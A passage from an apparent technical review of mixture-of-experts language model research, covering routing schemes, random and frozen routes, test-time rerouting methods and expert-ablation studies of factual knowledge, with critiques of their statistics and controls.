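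| Routing scheme | Mean perplexity over three runs |
|---|---|
| One round with 12 experts | 34.22 |
| One round with 12 experts and a learned output scale | 34.10 |
| Three rounds with 4 experts each | 34.65 |
| Three rounds, each with its own projection for routing | 34.05 |
| One to four rounds, depending on the layer | 34.60 |

An ordinary significance test can miss a difference when there is too little data, so Ternovtsii and Bilak used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a set margin in either direction. All ten pairs of schemes passed with a margin of 0.03 in loss, or about one point of perplexity.

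Six of the ten pairs differed detectably, so passing doesn't mean that the schemes are identical. The margin is also rather generous. A standard linear router's loss was 0.033 lower than that of the best of the five schemes, and the paper treats that difference as real. The linear router had over five times as many routing parameters, and giving the simplest scheme the same number closed two thirds of the gap. The router's capacity therefore mattered more than the number of rounds.

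A bigger problem is that the experts in this setting contributed little. A dense network with 12 neurons in each feed-forward layer and the same active computation reached a perplexity of 34.49, in the middle of the MoEs' range. Perplexity was 35.03 with frozen random routing vectors and 36.04 with a fixed formula based on position, each from a single run. Random routing was therefore 1.1 points worse than the best MoE run, which was only about 0.6 points better than the dense network. That loss is about twice the advantage of having experts, though the paper describes the results as graceful degradation. The results of Roller and Fan are stronger evidence that arbitrary routes can work, because their MoEs clearly beat dense networks with similar computation.

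The same study also compared the experts from two training runs that differed only in their random starting values. For each expert, the researchers listed the 20 words its output promotes most and found the closest match in the other run, which typically shared about five of those words. They describe this as roughly 500 times the random level, but that level is for a single random pair, whereas each expert had 1,024 possible matches. The best of 1,024 random lists would usually share one word, for an overlap of about 0.03 compared with the measured 0.13 to 0.15. The match is therefore about five times better than chance, which suggests that some roles recur but that the two sets of experts are far from the same.

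The weights didn't match at all between the runs. This is only weak evidence that the networks function differently, because two networks can represent the same information along different directions.

### Changing the routes after training

Ternovtsii and Bilak took a trained network with three rounds of selection and froze its routes by making the second and third rounds reuse the choices from the first. Perplexity rose 7.6%, from 34.62 to 37.26. Yet a network trained with only one round does slightly better than the unfrozen three-round network. Good performance therefore did not require the extra choices, but the network trained with them had come to depend on them.

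The amount of damage from freezing is surprising because the three rounds already selected nearly the same experts, with an average overlap of 0.97. The paper infers that the few changes between rounds are especially valuable. But freezing also fixes the experts' weights, which could otherwise change between rounds even when the selection didn't, so fixing the weights may account for some of the damage.

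The underlying problem, as Rosenbaum and colleagues describe it, is that the best routes depend on the modules' parameters and the best parameters depend on the routes. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) studies a similar effect in attention, where the "router" is a small gate that controls how much each token can read from each earlier one. In a model with 31 million parameters, training the gate and the model together gave a perplexity of 48.7, against 49.8 with a frozen random gate. When Aquino-Michaels froze a finished model and trained only the gate, perplexity fell from 46.9 to 37.3, the same as with no gate. The gate could learn useful routes, but in joint training the rest of the model adapted to whatever gate it had.

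A test on Qwen3-1.7B measured this adaptation more directly. Aquino-Michaels put gates on all 28 layers and varied how many layers' attention parameters could change:

| Layers free to adapt | Perplexity, learned gate | Perplexity, random gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7 | 42.3 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 21.0 |
| 8 | 10.5 | 17.4 |

A random gate hurt less when more of the model could adapt, but it was still much worse than a learned gate with eight layers free to adapt. Ternovtsii and Bilak cite this work as showing that the gap disappears at 1.7 billion parameters, but that is true only of a separate test with a gate on a single layer. In that test, a random gate was only 0.10 points worse than no gate, so learned routes could hardly have helped. Both tests concern attention rather than experts, and the training was short.

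The clearest test of random routing to experts comes from *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), which replaced the routers of a trained image model with random ones. Replacing the router in one layer at a time did little harm in most of the middle layers but more in the last two MoE layers. Replacing all the routers from the first layer up to a chosen layer made accuracy fall quickly as more layers were included. Later layers can presumably compensate for one bad routing choice more easily than for a series of them, so testing layers one at a time can make routing look less important than it is.

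### Are there better routes for a given question?

If a router makes mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, correcting its choices should improve the answers. *C3PO* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) tests this by adjusting the routing weights separately for each test question. It finds similar questions that the model has already answered correctly and changes the weights to reduce the error on those. It works best when it changes only the last token's routing in the last five layers.

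On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the average score rose from 69.9% to 79.2% for OLMoE and from 66.4% to 74.4% for a DeepSeekMoE model. Another method, which used the same reference questions to train vectors added to the prompt, reached only 72.2% and 68.8%. Access to those questions therefore doesn't explain the whole gain. But the model produces its answer at the last token, so the new routes may partly improve how it expresses what it already knows. The same concern applies to the earlier experiment that masked dominant experts.

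Li and colleagues also optimised the weights using the correct answer to each test question, which raised the scores to 85.2% and 80.8%. They attribute the gap of about 15 points between these scores and the original ones to poor routing. This probably overstates the effect of routing, because optimising with the correct answer can push the model towards it even if something else caused the original mistake.

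Roller and colleagues report an extreme case of the same problem. They chose each expert using the next token, which the network was supposed to predict, and perplexity fell to 1.97. The routes worked well only because they revealed most of the answer. With 64 experts and a vocabulary of 8,008 tokens, the choice of expert narrows the next token to about 125 possibilities.

Su, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rewiring Experts on the Fly*, avoid reference questions altogether. Their method adds an adjustable number to each expert's router score:

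new score = zᵢ + δᵢ

Each layer has its own δ values, which start at zero and apply to every token. The method tunes them in five steps so that the model predicts its prompt better. It then repeats the tuning after every 128 generated tokens, using all the text so far. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks of programming, mathematics and general knowledge.

| Model | Unchanged | C3PO | Su and colleagues' method |
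|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 50.9 | 48.1 | 53.6 |
| OLMoE | 33.6 | 34.3 | 36.1 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 41.8 | 39.8 | 43.7 |

The gains are consistent but modest. For example, OLMoE's 5.5-point gain on one programming benchmark amounts to nine more problems solved out of 164. Su and colleagues found that C3PO made two of the three models worse, though they didn't repeat the original test exactly. They gave C3PO only 100 reference questions per benchmark and had the models write out their answers.

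The paper's own method is also sensitive to how it changes the routes. Adjusting all layers equally left DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score at 50.7, slightly below the original. The successful version scales each layer's updates by a weight based on how decisive its router is. Since the weights sum to 1 across layers, this version presumably makes much smaller changes, which might explain the improvement as much as identifying the right layers does.

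Su and colleagues attribute poor routing to distribution shift, but their main results don't compare familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. When they placed worked examples from unrelated subjects before some of the questions, rerouting helped, but it also helped when the examples were relevant. They didn't test whether adjusting an equally small set of parameters outside the router would work just as well. The gains show that a model's own routes are not the best available for every input, but it remains unknown how much of the accuracy lost under a shift is due to the router.

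### Removing the experts behind a fact

A language model may recall a fact in one language but not in another. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, used this inconsistency to look for the experts that a fact depends on. One of their questions was which species people most typically associate with the first stone tools (*Homo habilis*). They put each question to GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion parameters) and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 12 to 42 languages.

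For each question, they averaged every expert's routing weight over the prompt and the answer, then tested whether the weight tended to be higher in the languages where the model answered correctly. With roughly 4,500 experts per model, a 5% significance threshold would let through over 200 by chance, so they also required a minimum difference in weight. To avoid selecting experts with more general functions, they excluded the first and last layers, subtracted each language's average weights and left out experts that were prominent in many questions.

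The final set for each question had at most 25 experts, and about 20 on average in GLM-4.5-Air. The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong when these experts were blocked and the question was asked again.

| Experts removed | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

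This effect is large for about 0.3% of a model's experts, and mostly specific to the question. Still, the model could usually give the answer in at least one language. GLM-4.5-Air lost the answer in every language for only 69 of 381 questions.

Removing experts also turned 3% to 4% of wrong answers into right ones, compared with about 2% from ordinary variation between runs. Bandarkar and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can reach the same fact by more than one route. If so, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the removed experts were unimportant, because other experts may have produced it instead. Removal was also less effective for questions the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. The method can't be used on facts that a model gets right in every language, so its results may not apply to the best-established knowledge.

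The researchers acknowledge that these results don't show that the experts store the fact. Removing an expert would also make the answer *Homo habilis* disappear if that expert's role was to recognise that the question asked for a species name, or to pass the subject of the question on to later layers. In a brief further test, the researchers raised the router scores of the experts they had found, so that the model would use them more. This didn't help the model answer correctly, so those experts were often necessary for the answer but not sufficient.

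### What a removal measures

Blocking an expert usually does more than delete its output. In the earlier example of four modules with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, A and B run with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If someone blocks A, the router brings in C and recalculates the weights, which become 0.71 for B and 0.29 for C. The layer's output therefore changes by

−0.73 × A's output + 0.44 × B's output + 0.29 × C's output

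Suppose a router sends a token to experts A and B. If A is blocked, the router may choose expert C instead and give B more weight, so any damage could come from losing A, amplifying B or adding C. Bandarkar and colleagues blocked experts in this way. Two other tests could check the result: deleting A's output without changing the other experts' routing weights, and replacing A's output with its average. A conclusion about A is safer if all three methods agree.

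The choice of comparison experts matters just as much. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8 of 128 experts run for each token, so a random expert runs on about 6% of tokens. If the experts found for a question run on 30% of its tokens, removing them disturbs about five times as many tokens as removing random ones. Experts found for a different question may also rarely run on this one. So neither comparison in the table rules out that removing any heavily used experts would do similar damage.

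A better control would remove experts that are in the same layers and run equally often and with equal routing weight on the same question, but whose weights don't differ between right and wrong answers. Their outputs should also be the same size, since a larger output can have more effect at the same weight. It would also help to use half the languages to find the experts and the other half to test their removal, so that chance patterns don't influence both steps.

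Removing a "chemistry" expert may lower chemistry scores by ten points, but the label is plausible only if scores in other subjects fall much less. The model's scores in those subjects must also start well above chance, which was a problem in the tests on Monet.

Tests of redundancy need similar care. *DeepSeekMoE* blocked each token's highest-scoring experts and let the router choose from the rest. The loss rose more than in an MoE with fewer, larger experts that had started at the same loss, and the paper concludes that its experts are less redundant. Ternovtsii and Bilak cite a seemingly contrary result from *MoE Lens* (2026), in which a DeepSeekMoE model had only about 5% higher perplexity when it used one routed expert per token instead of six. Both results make sense if each token depends mainly on its top expert, because removing that expert would then do much more harm than removing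 the other five.

Neither test shows whether two experts can do the same job, because neither runs one expert in place of the other on the same tokens. Ternovtsii and Bilak describe this kind of substitution in *BuddyMoE* (2026), which replaces experts that are not in fast memory with similar ones and loses very little accuracy. This suggests that some experts in a trained model can replace one another, but not that any two can, because the method chooses substitutes for their similarity.
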